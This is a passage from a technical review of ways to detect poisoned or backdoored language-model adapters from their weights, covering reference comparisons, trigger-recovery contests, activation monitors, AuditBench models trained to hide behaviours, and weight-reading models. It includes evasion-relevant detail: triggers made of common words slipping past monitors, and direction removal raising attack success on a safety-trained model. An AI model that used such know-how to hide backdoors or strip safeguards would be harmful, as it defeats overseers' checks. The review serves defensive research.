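No independent replication of Z-PEFT seems to exist yet, and Pitzalis and colleagues plan to release their code only once the paper is accepted. Newer work has mostly moved away from classifying adapters. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a method that uses spikes in an adapter's internal activity to flag individual inputs that contain a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on eight backdoored models, four of them from third parties. In all eight, prompts with the trigger stood out clearly from a random baseline. Unlike the weight-only detectors, both methods require running the suspect model.

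Other researchers search the weights for the content of the attack. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how to recover words of the trigger without running the suspect model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that turn the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into ranked lists of words. These methods need no labelled collection of poisoned models, so they don't depend on which attacks a training set includes. But someone still has to decide whether the words they produce point to a backdoor or to ordinary fine-tuning.

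## How much can comparison with a clean reference show?

Trained detectors need poisoned adapters to learn from, and they often fail on attacks missing from their training examples. An inspector can instead compare a suspect model only with clean ones and look for anything unusual. How much this comparison can show depends on which clean models the inspector has.

### Four kinds of reference

| Reference | What the comparison can reveal | What it assumes |
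|---|---|---|
| The base model | what fine-tuning changed | the base is the right one and is itself clean |
| A clean fine-tune for the same task | changes that the task does not explain | the task and training settings match |
| A bank of assorted clean fine-tunes | whether an update is unusual for its base model | the bank covers tasks and settings like the suspect's |
| Other participants' updates in federated training | whether one participant differs from the rest | most participants are clean |

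Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives the update but does not show whether that update is normal. Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting the same base from every model shifts them all equally, so subtraction alone cannot make clean and poisoned models easier to separate with a linear classifier. Subtraction helped them most when they also divided each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries. After subtraction, that standard deviation reflects the size of the update instead of mostly the base weights, so dividing by it lets the classifier compare updates of different sizes.

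A clean fine-tune for the same task gives a closer comparison. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a method that subtracts such a model's weights from the suspect's and looks up the difference in a library of differences left by known attacks. The method can only find attacks that are already in the library. Checking only whether the suspect falls outside the range of clean models doesn't require a library, but it treats any harmless oddity as a sign of poisoning.

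Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a bank of 400 clean adapters for each base model, 50 from each of eight datasets. The 50 clean adapters in each test set came from four of those datasets, with new seeds. The detector's perfect score therefore doesn't show how often it would flag a clean adapter for a task outside the bank, such as translation. The adapters in the bank also all shared one training recipe. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which screens image-generator adapters for child sexual abuse material, varies the recipe among its harmless training adapters so that the classifier is less likely to learn the recipe instead of the content.

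In federated training, many participants train copies of one model on their own data and send only their weight updates to a server, which averages them. The server can compare these updates with one another. Because the participants start from the same weights and usually follow the same procedure, their updates match each other better than adapters from unrelated sources do. But if most participants hold some poisoned data, none of them stands out. Lelle cites Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), who distributed poisoned examples among otherwise honest participants. With less than 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences designed to find malicious participants did not detect it.

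The sketch of a training step suggests why. Suppose every update contains the same poison mark of size 0.1, plus a part of size 1 that points in an unrelated direction for each participant. Averaging 100 updates leaves the mark at 0.1 but shrinks the rest to about the same size, because unrelated directions partly cancel. Comparing the participants with one another cannot reveal the mark, because they all share it.

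### Four clean adapters for one task

Lelle's experiment tests the second kind of reference, a clean fine-tune for the same task, under nearly ideal conditions. All the adapters for a given base model and rank learned the same prompt-labelling task from the same clean examples, with the same learning rate and 200 training steps, even when the training set also contained poisoned examples. Each step used 16 examples, so training went through the clean set a little under six times.

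For each modified matrix, Lelle computed

s = ‖BA‖_F / √(rows × columns),

which is the root-mean-square size of an entry in BA. The detector's score is the standard deviation of s over all the matrices in the adapter. It was the best of 19 statistics on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The table gives its range in units of 10⁻⁴, with the number of adapters in brackets:

| Base model and rank | Clean | Poisoned | AUROC |
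|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 (3) | 0.829–0.855 (3) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 (4) | 1.062–1.119 (30) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 (3) | 1.304–1.343 (3) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 (4) | 0.573–0.642 (19) | 0.64 |

At rank 16 on the small model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored above all four clean ones. If poisoning made no difference and the adapters were independent, this result would occur about once in 46,000 experiments. The adapters are not fully independent, since the 30 poisoned ones share three seeds, but chance is still a poor explanation.

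The threshold is much less reliable than the difference. Lelle set it at the highest clean value, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, so it necessarily flags none of the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of having the highest value and being flagged. Reducing the expected false-positive rate to 1% this way would take 99 clean adapters.

The margin is also narrow. In the published figures, the gap between the groups is 0.010, about a third of the clean adapters' range of 0.028. Lelle, however, describes the gap as about an order of magnitude larger than the spread among the clean adapters.

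It is also unclear what the statistic detected. Lelle reports no clean control with as many extra examples as the poisoned sets. The score also rose when there were too few poisoned examples for the attack to work, and three were enough to exceed the threshold (1.060 × 10⁻⁴). A few honest labelling mistakes might have the same effect.

### When the seed matters more than the poison

The detector did worse on Qwen 2.5 7B than on the small model, even though the attack was more effective. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on 96% of triggered prompts, compared with 31% on the small model. Yet 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. The AUROC was 0.64, meaning the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. None of the other statistics reached an AUROC of 0.70.

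The scores depended mostly on the seed. In these experiments, the seed determines the adapter's random starting values, the order of the training examples, and which prompts are poisoned. Seed 1 gave scores of 5.73 to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ whether or not the data contained poison, while seed 42 gave 6.23 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. An inspector who compared a poisoned adapter from seed 1 with a clean one from seed 42 would conclude that poisoning lowers the score.

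One measure of signal strength is the average shift caused by poisoning divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. For the small model this is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.2. For the 7B model it is 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, which Lelle gives as 0.26. The shift is about nine times smaller in the 7B model than in the small one, and the seed noise is about twice as large.

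If clean and poisoned scores both followed bell curves of the same width, a ratio of 4.2 would give an AUROC of 0.999, and a ratio of 0.26 would give 0.57. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean adapters, the inspector would catch over 99% of poisoned ones in the first case and about 8% in the second.

Even the small shift on the 7B model may come largely from the seeds. The four adapters with the most poison, 20 to 50 examples, all used seed 42, which tends to give high scores. The other 15 poisoned adapters were spread evenly over three seeds, and their average score was 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.13 × 10⁻⁵ for the clean adapters.

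Comparing adapters with the same seed removes some of the noise. Seed 1 had the lowest score at every poison count, so its scores can be read from Lelle's published ranges:

| Poisoned examples | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (× 10⁻⁵) | 5.78 | 5.77 | 5.73 | 5.76 | 6.00 | 5.80 |

Three of the five poisoned adapters scored below the clean one. With 15 poisoned examples, where the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time, the score was only 0.3% higher than without any. The seeds are therefore not the whole problem. This statistic hardly responds to a working backdoor in the 7B model. (The match isn't exact, because adding examples to the data also changes their order.)

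Lelle suggests measuring differences from clean adapters trained with several seeds instead of using absolute scores. Subtracting the average clean score would not help, because it lowers every score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The inspector would need to use a separate baseline for each set of starting values or compare whole matrices instead of single scores.

*Stable-LoRA* (2026) offers a possible reason why the starting values matter so much. During LoRA training, B grows quickly from small values, while the norm of A stays fairly steady and never falls below its initial level. A's random starting values therefore influence the update throughout training. But Lelle changed the starting values and the order of examples together, so it is unclear which caused the variation.

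### A different model needs a different statistic

On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of norms was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.56. The average norm and three other statistics each separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. For the average norm, the highest clean value was 1.791 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.810 × 10⁻⁴, a gap of 1.1%.

With only three clean and three poisoned adapters in this comparison, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest in one experiment out of 20. Lelle tried many statistics, so some could have succeeded by chance. The average norm is a better candidate than most because it had already reached 0.98 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. But an inspector who chose the best statistic on Qwen and applied it to Llama would have learned very little.

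The thresholds do not carry over between ranks either. Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's settings file and using a separate threshold for each rank, about 0.813 × 10⁻⁴ for rank 8 and 1.281 × 10⁻⁴ for rank 32. Each threshold is the highest of only three clean values, so the next clean adapter would have a one-in-four chance of exceeding it.

The comparison across ranks may have a simpler problem. The formula omits the constant α/r, by which the software multiplies BA. At rank 16 this makes no difference, because α was also 16. The other settings stayed the same, so the constant should be 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. If the published scores leave out this constant, the true clean ranges are about 1.55 to 1.63 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 8 and 0.63 to 0.64 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 32. The change to the model would then get smaller as the rank rises, although the published scores get larger.

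### Innocent reasons for an unusual update

On the small Qwen model, poisoning raised the score by 4.4% on average. Ordinary training choices can easily have effects of that size.

A higher learning rate could also raise the score. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) analyses how each training step changes a layer's output. The part that comes from changing A grows in proportion to the learning rate, the current size of B, and the constant that multiplies BA. At the low ranks people usually choose, it also grows roughly with the square root of the rank. If the score grew in proportion to the learning rate, raising the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.00021 would increase the score by 5%, slightly more than the poison did.

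A high learning rate can also introduce strong new directions into the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) counts "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that are nearly perpendicular to the strong directions of the base. In rank-8 adapters trained on a dataset of sentence pairs, their number rose with the learning rate when other settings were fixed. A detector that looks for a strong new direction might therefore flag an honest publisher's model because it was trained at too high a learning rate.

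The length of training matters because B starts at zero and grows during training, so two publishers with the same data can get updates of different sizes if one stops earlier. Lelle did not vary the number of steps. The reversed scores on AdaLoRA suggest that the adapter method also matters.

The size of the update depends partly on how much the task requires the model to learn. The clean scores on Qwen 2.5 7B were about 41% lower than on the 1.5B model. (Lelle reports roughly 60% lower, but the 7B scores are roughly 60% of the others.) Lelle suggests the scores may be lower because the larger model already represents what it needs for the task. If so, a clean adapter for an unfamiliar language or an unusual output format could have a much larger update than one for a task the base model already does well.

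Dataset size affects a model's weights strongly enough that it can be inferred from them. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of one to six pictures, keeping all other settings fixed. Smaller sets gave larger updates, which the researchers attribute to faster overfitting. They then trained a predictor on 90 adapters. For each layer, it finds the training adapter with the most similar singular values and counts that adapter's dataset size as a vote. The size with the most votes is the prediction.

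| Number of training images | Correct, singular values | Correct, Frobenius norm only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86.1% | 85.3% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 91.9% | 86.5% |

For the smallest sets, the predictions were off by 0.36 images on average. These are image models, and most of the sets were tiny, so a language model trained on thousands of examples may behave differently. If the same pattern holds for language models, the number of extra examples cannot explain why Lelle's poisoned adapters have larger norms, because more data should have made the norms smaller. The conflicting labels or the trigger are more likely causes.

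Other researchers try to infer more than dataset size from weights. *Learning on LoRAs* proposes neural networks that take LoRA weights as input and predict the model's accuracy on a task or properties of its training data. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) mentions an earlier large study that trained classifiers to predict training settings from weights. An inspector could use such predictions to choose better-matched references, but the poison may also distort the weights on which the predictions are based.

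### Finding the right base

All of these comparisons require the correct base model, and publishers often don't name it. On Hugging Face, the base-model field is optional and unverified, and over 60% of models have no documented parent, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Even with the right pair of models, an inspector can mix up parent and child. Subtracting either from the other gives the same norms and singular values, so these statistics won't reveal the mistake.

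Several recent methods identify a model's parent from the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared over 110 pairs of open models. The distribution of a model's singular values was enough to tell apart different families and independently trained models. Distinguishing models with the same base also required comparing the corresponding directions. These directions differed even between models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, which matters when an inspector has to choose between several releases of one base.

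*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score that identifies a model's descendants after fine-tuning, merging with a LoRA adapter, pruning (removing weights) or quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits). The score also distinguishes descendants from distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's answers but do not inherit its weights. The paper warns that such scores do not prove where a model came from and that an inspector should check them against release records.

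Some methods don't need the suspect's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which model descends from which by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to given answers. This can identify a candidate base, but the inspector still needs both models' weights to compute the weight update. The paper notes that a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) works less well without the base model's weights.

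If the base model is missing, several models fine-tuned from it may be enough to reconstruct it. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* cites Horwitz and colleagues, who recovered a model's original weights from multiple LoRA fine-tunes. Each fine-tuned matrix equals the base matrix plus a low-rank update, so the base must differ from each of them by a low-rank matrix, and few matrices meet that condition.

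### Merged, rounded and repeatedly fine-tuned models

People often combine several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their weights. The merged model contains a fraction of each parent's update, so the changes from a poisoned parent are weaker and mixed with the others. *modelDNA* can estimate these fractions from a sample of the weights. If a model is 70% one parent and 30% another, almost any sample has the same proportions, and a least-squares fit recovers them. For one published merge, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. However, it needs the parents' fingerprints, and the proportions do not show which parent was poisoned.

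An inspector could also mistake rounding for poison when comparing a suspect adapter that has been merged into its base weights with references that have not. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A typical entry in the updates that Lelle measured is about 0.0002. Merging such an adapter into base weights of around 0.02 adds a rounding error of about 0.000035 to a typical entry, which raises the norm of the recovered update by about 1.5%. Poisoning raised the norms by a similar amount, 0.4% to 2.9%.

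Stronger compression can hide the update almost completely. A 4-bit format has only 16 values. If they cover the range from −0.06 to 0.06 evenly, neighbouring values are 0.008 apart, or 40 times the size of a typical update entry. Most weights then round to the same value with or without the fine-tuning, and the rest change by a whole step.

A model may also have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning by different people. Subtracting the original base's weights gives the sum of all the updates, and a small poisoned round may barely change the norm of that sum. Subtracting the immediate parent's weights isolates the last round, but the difference then excludes any poison from earlier rounds. The inspector would have to examine each round separately, which requires every intermediate model.

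*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a statistical test that selects a set of likely relatives from a list of candidates. The set contains every true relative on the list with a probability that the user chooses. The paper's experiments include chains of up to three generations and models of up to 3 billion weights. The test can't identify an intermediate model that nobody released.

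### A base that was already poisoned

If the base model already contained the backdoor, as in Luong and Chen's experiments, the backdoor does not appear in the update. Comparing the suspect with clean adapters does not help, because models made with adapters trained on the same poisoned base would also contain the backdoor, and the suspect would look normal beside them.

Lelle assumes that the attacker cannot change the base, because its weights are public and anyone can verify them by hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the inspector has the same file as everyone else, but not that the file is clean. If the base is a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, the inspector can subtract that model's weights and examine the difference. The inspector can do the same for each earlier model in the chain except the first, which started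 from random numbers and has no earlier model to subtract.

### What a well-matched reference would need

The clean adapters should start from the same base model release as the suspect and modify the same projections with the same rank and α. An inspector can usually read these settings from the adapter's configuration file. The learning rate, number of steps, dataset size and task should match too, but the publisher may not disclose them. If the suspect is a merged model, the inspector should merge the references in the same way and store them in the same number format.

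Some reference adapters should also be trained on harmless versions of what a poisoner would add. One group could get extra examples with correct labels, and another a stock phrase that always leads to the same harmless answer. If these adapters score as high as the poisoned ones, the statistic measures repetition or extra data rather than tampering. The inspector also needs many seeds and has to choose the statistic before looking at the suspect adapter.

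Even a closely matched clean reference may not be enough. The clean and poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B had the same task, rank, learning rate and number of steps, but the statistic still failed. The inspector also needs to show, by deliberately poisoning adapters on the same base model, that poison changes the chosen statistic more than the random seed does.

A company that gives its own data to a contractor for fine-tuning is in the best position to make this comparison, because it knows the task and the data and can specify the settings. It can repeat the training with many seeds and check whether the contractor's model falls within the range of the results. A public repository has to accept adapters trained on unknown data with unknown settings. Its clean references must cover all that variety, which widens the clean range and makes a poisoned adapter more likely to fall inside it.

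## Can the weight update reveal what the model was taught?

An unusual weight update can have harmless causes, so an odd statistic is at most a reason to look closer. A readable description of what the update taught the model is more useful because it can be tested. If an inspector infers from the weights that an adapter makes the model praise one company whenever a prompt mentions a certain city, anyone can run the model on such prompts and check.

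Even a correct description of what the model learned cannot establish that the fine-tuning was poisoned, because that depends on who put the examples into the training data and why.

### Words that move in the embedding table

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a 2024 contest that produced an early success. They trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, using data in which people had marked the safer of two answers. They poisoned 25% of the data so that a secret string, different for each copy, switched the refusals off. Contestants had to find the strings.

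The two best teams looked at each token's embedding, the 4,096 numbers that represent it when it enters the model. They reasoned that the trigger's tokens appear abnormally often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should change more than those of other tokens. The winning team, TML, compared each copy of the model with the other four. For each comparison it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, then kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates out of 32,001 for four of the copies, and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million possible five-token triggers, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary.

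The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its final exclamation mark ("GlobalWarmingIsReal!"). For the second trigger, only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the rest, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

The five copies were nearly ideal references for one another because they shared a base model and differed mainly in their triggers. Rando and colleagues concede that an inspector is unlikely to have several such models. The method also finds nothing in a typical LoRA adapter, because the adapter changes the projections inside the layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged.

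The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, so the contest tested whether they could find a trigger, not whether they could detect poisoning. Finding a string that draws harmful answers doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, because ordinary models can have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. With a different search, TML found a string that drew more harmful answers from one model than the planted trigger did, and the two shared no tokens.

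### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, need only the fine-tuned model and its base. They subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ΔW, and treat its strongest output directions as the behaviours that fine-tuning added. They use two matrices per layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection, because both write directly into the residual stream. Anything ΔW adds to a matrix's output is a combination of ΔW's left singular vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 with the largest singular values from each matrix, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

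These directions are lists of numbers, so the method has to run the model to find what activates them. At each token, it computes the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity and every direction. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The method records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction and flags any input that goes outside this range. For example, if ordinary traffic has stayed between −0.08 and 0.11 on one direction, the method flags a token at 0.35 and raises the upper limit to 0.35.

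This method needs no poisoned examples, because it takes the directions from the weights and the normal range from ordinary traffic. Methods that look for unusual patterns in the activity alone usually need to see the trigger many times. Zhong and Raghunathan showed this on one of the contest models using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. The analysis separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. A single direction from the weights separated them cleanly. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so here too the backdoor did not dominate the update.

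The false alarm rate also has an upper limit. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can be much lower, because one odd input often sets records on many directions at once.

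Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on two large collections of chats, then gave the backdoored models prompts with the trigger:

| Fine-tuning | Trigger type | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on calibration chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BadNet | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | composite | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | multi-trigger | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
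| LoRA | sleeper agent | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | virtual prompt injection | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | BadNet | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | composite | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | multi-trigger | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Human feedback (contest models) | BadNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

They summarise the detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% for the multi-trigger LoRA model. They suspect that its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the calibration chats, and a repeat with other words gave a much better result. This explanation seems reasonable, but it also means that a trigger made of everyday words can go undetected within the normal range.

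On the contest models, the weight-based monitor did far better than BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's answers. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, when set to flag 2% of ordinary inputs. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% at a similar or lower false-positive rate.

The detection rates apply to the first time a trigger appears. Each alarm widens the range, so in the example above a second triggered prompt at 0.34 would not raise an alarm. Someone therefore has to investigate each alarm when it occurs. The monitor also can't detect a trigger that nobody types, so a repository can't rely on it to screen an adapter before anyone uses it.

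The monitor also detects fine-tuning that isn't poisoning. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to models that developers had trained to forget something for legitimate reasons. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to break off harmful answers. For a third model, trained to forget dangerous biology and computer security, the rate was only 36%.

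Removing a direction from the model's activity can show whether that direction matters to the behaviour, which a large weight shift alone cannot show. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this to the model trained to forget dangerous biology, it regained about 77% of its original performance on a biology test. On the model trained to break off harmful answers, the same technique, combined with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82%. A method for inspecting weights can evidently also help someone remove a model's safety training.

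They also tried the method on three widely used models without looking for anything in particular. They ran a million chats through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected the chats that gave the most extreme values on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those chats had in common. For Qwen, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen also used emoji most often when tested on 50 prompts where one would suit, including them in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

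OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check what the method had missed. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples they drew from its fine-tuning data, but no summary mentioned politics. They suggest these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. Finding no direction for a topic therefore does not rule out that the topic was in the training data, even at shares typical of poisoning experiments.

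### Putting words or names to a direction

One could skip the million chats by projecting the directions onto the vocabulary, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did for a single matrix. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) describes a wider search over adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The researchers projected the top directions of the attention output and down matrices in every layer, and their opposites, which produced hundreds of ranked word lists. For every adapter, most of the game's command words topped at least one list. A suspicious word at the top of a list is therefore weak evidence unless the lists of comparable adapters lack it.

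In the same paper, one adapter had learned a rule that the model followed in 90% of 60 test games. The model followed the rule 92% of the time with only the adapter's MLP changes applied, and 7% of the time with only its attention changes. This is another reason not to examine the attention matrices alone.

Another approach starts from a behaviour that the inspector already has in mind. In *Editing models with task arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) treated the difference between fine-tuned and original weights as a direction that one can add to a model or subtract from it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* refines this by fine-tuning the model twice on small datasets, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite:

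D = ΔW_bad − ΔW_good.

The subtraction matters because both updates contain the topic, the format and everything else that the two datasets share. Suppose each update has only two entries, one for the topic and one for the behaviour. If ΔW_bad is (3, 1) and ΔW_good is (3, −1), their difference D is (0, 2). A harmless adapter on the same topic, (3, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with ΔW_bad and 0 with D. An adapter that has picked up some of the bad behaviour, (3, 0.5), has a similarity of 0.99 with ΔW_bad and 0.16 with D, so D distinguishes the two adapters much more clearly.

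For monitoring, the researchers propose measuring how similar a suspect model's weight update is to D. They apply this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They compare updates from such a dataset with updates from a control dataset, and expect the misaligned model's update to be more similar to D.

This method needs no trigger and no traffic, and two fine-tuning runs take much less work than the hundreds of labelled adapters used for the trained classifiers. But the inspector has to think of the right behaviour in advance, because a direction for flattery would probably not detect a backdoor that prints "HACKED". It is also hard to decide how much similarity is suspicious. The normal level has to be measured on clean adapters, because two fine-tunes of the same base are never quite unrelated. Two unrelated updates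 with 16.8 million entries would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002, so a similarity of 0.01 could be far above chance and still be normal for fine-tunes of the same base. A high score would indicate a learned tendency, which could come from poison or from badly chosen data.

### A test set of hidden behaviours

AuditBench is a collection of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to measure how often an automated investigator with a given tool can identify the hidden behaviour.

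The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many opening passages, which the investigated model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less, and none of the tools examined the weights.

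The models that had learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing it were much easier to investigate than those that had learned it from chats demonstrating it. This fits the finding in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's internal activity, so simple tools can reveal the subject. For each chat-trained model, half of the 6,000 chats demonstrated the hidden behaviour, a far larger share than in most backdoor experiments.

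All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knows this. The benchmark therefore would not penalise an inspection tool that falsely reported a sinister behaviour for every clean adapter.

### Cutting the update down to one direction

The forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a low-compute way to make these models reveal their hidden behaviour. The AuditBench developers trained one adapter for the hidden behaviour and another to conceal it, then added the two together. In the document-trained example that the post examines, most of the resulting matrices have one dominant direction. The post's researchers guessed that this direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment. They kept only the strongest direction in every matrix, asked the altered model 15 questions about its quirks and gave the answers to GPT-5,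 which had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

GPT-5 identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of the document-trained models but in only 18% to 38% of the chat-trained ones. The researchers point out that even before the concealment training, chat-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models. Removing the concealment can't make a model confess to behaviour it can't describe.

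The higher figures aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's 58%, because GPT-5 may be better at guessing than Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking the uncut adapters the same questions, with GPT-5 judging the answers, would show how much the cutting adds.

The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 biases in an automated grader of its answers. They identified none of the biases when they kept one direction in each matrix, and three biases when they kept two or three directions. A backdoored adapter that has also learned a legitimate task is probably closer to this case, since the strongest direction may reflect that task. All of this requires running the altered model.

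### Language models that read adapters

In *LoRAcles*, an ICML workshop paper, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English, without running the suspect model.

*LoRAcles* creates training examples by fine-tuning many small adapters on a few web documents each. Because the documents used for each adapter are known, questions with known answers can be generated automatically, without anyone supplying examples of poisoning. A typical question asks what the model was trained to know or do. The training data on Hugging Face contain sets of 1 to 22 documents on subjects such as asthma, aquarium cleaning and a sinkhole in Atlanta.

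According to a Hugging Face model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, the software turns the weights into input by computing the 16 strongest directions for each of seven matrices in each of 48 layers. This gives 5,376 vectors of the same length as the reading model's running vector. The software adds these vectors at marked positions near the start of the network, where the model processes them much like words.

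On 181 adapters held out of training, this version gave the tokens of the correct answer about 2.4 times as much probability, on average, when it received the adapter's own directions as when it received another adapter's. Random numbers worked better as input than the wrong adapter's directions, so the model must be using the weights.

The conversion also discards information. The software rescales every direction to a standard length before adding it, so the reader receives the order of the directions but not the size of the update. It also computes the directions from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ, depending on the matrix, and both products stay the same if every entry of ΔW changes sign. An adapter that pushes the model towards some behaviour would therefore give the reader the same input as its exact opposite. Real clean and poisoned adapters are not exact opposites, but losing the sign could still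 make it harder to tell whether a medical adapter learned to recommend a vaccine or to argue against it. According to the card, the reader is reliable on topics but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe LoRAcles as the best method so far on AuditBench and the first to have some success at describing triggers that depend on meaning. *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) reports scores for a development version from April 2026. At least one of six answers identified the behaviour for 78.6% of the AuditBench models, and 56.0% of individual answers were correct. On 20 backdoors, at least one of four answers named the trigger in 60% of cases, and 30% of individual answers did. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because ceselder chose this version partly for its results on the same tests. Five more rounds of training had lowered the trigger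 score from 60% to 35%.

An inspector can tolerate many wrong guesses about triggers if they can test them. Trying four guesses on the running model takes only minutes, and a trigger that works is far stronger evidence than any statistic of the weights. Wrong guesses matter more when the behaviour is hard to test or when a repository can't run the adapter.

In a series of smaller runs listed in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of training adapters from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the AuditBench score from 14.3% to 30.4%, but the trigger score fell from 40% to 15%. That drop, from eight backdoors to three, may be partly noise.

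Two related methods make the suspect model describe itself. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (Goel et al., 2025) trains an adapter that, when applied to a fine-tuned model, makes it describe what its fine-tuning changed. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) similarly trains many models with known behaviours, such as acting as a car mechanic who plays down safety problems, then trains one adapter to make all of them report their behaviour. These methods also learn from labelled examples, but they output a description, which an inspector can check, rather than a verdict. Unlike LoRAcles, they require running the suspect model.

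De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that LoRAcles make things up and report only the most prominent changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. Given an adapter trained on 99% honest medical answers and 1% backdoor examples, a LoRAcle would most likely describe it as "medical advice" and omit the backdoor. Poisoning that works without a trigger may be no easier to detect. The card for another development version, *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, gives an AuditBench score of 72.8%, but neither that version nor any other in its family detected a finance model with emergent misalignment.

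## Does the signal survive an attacker who expects inspection?

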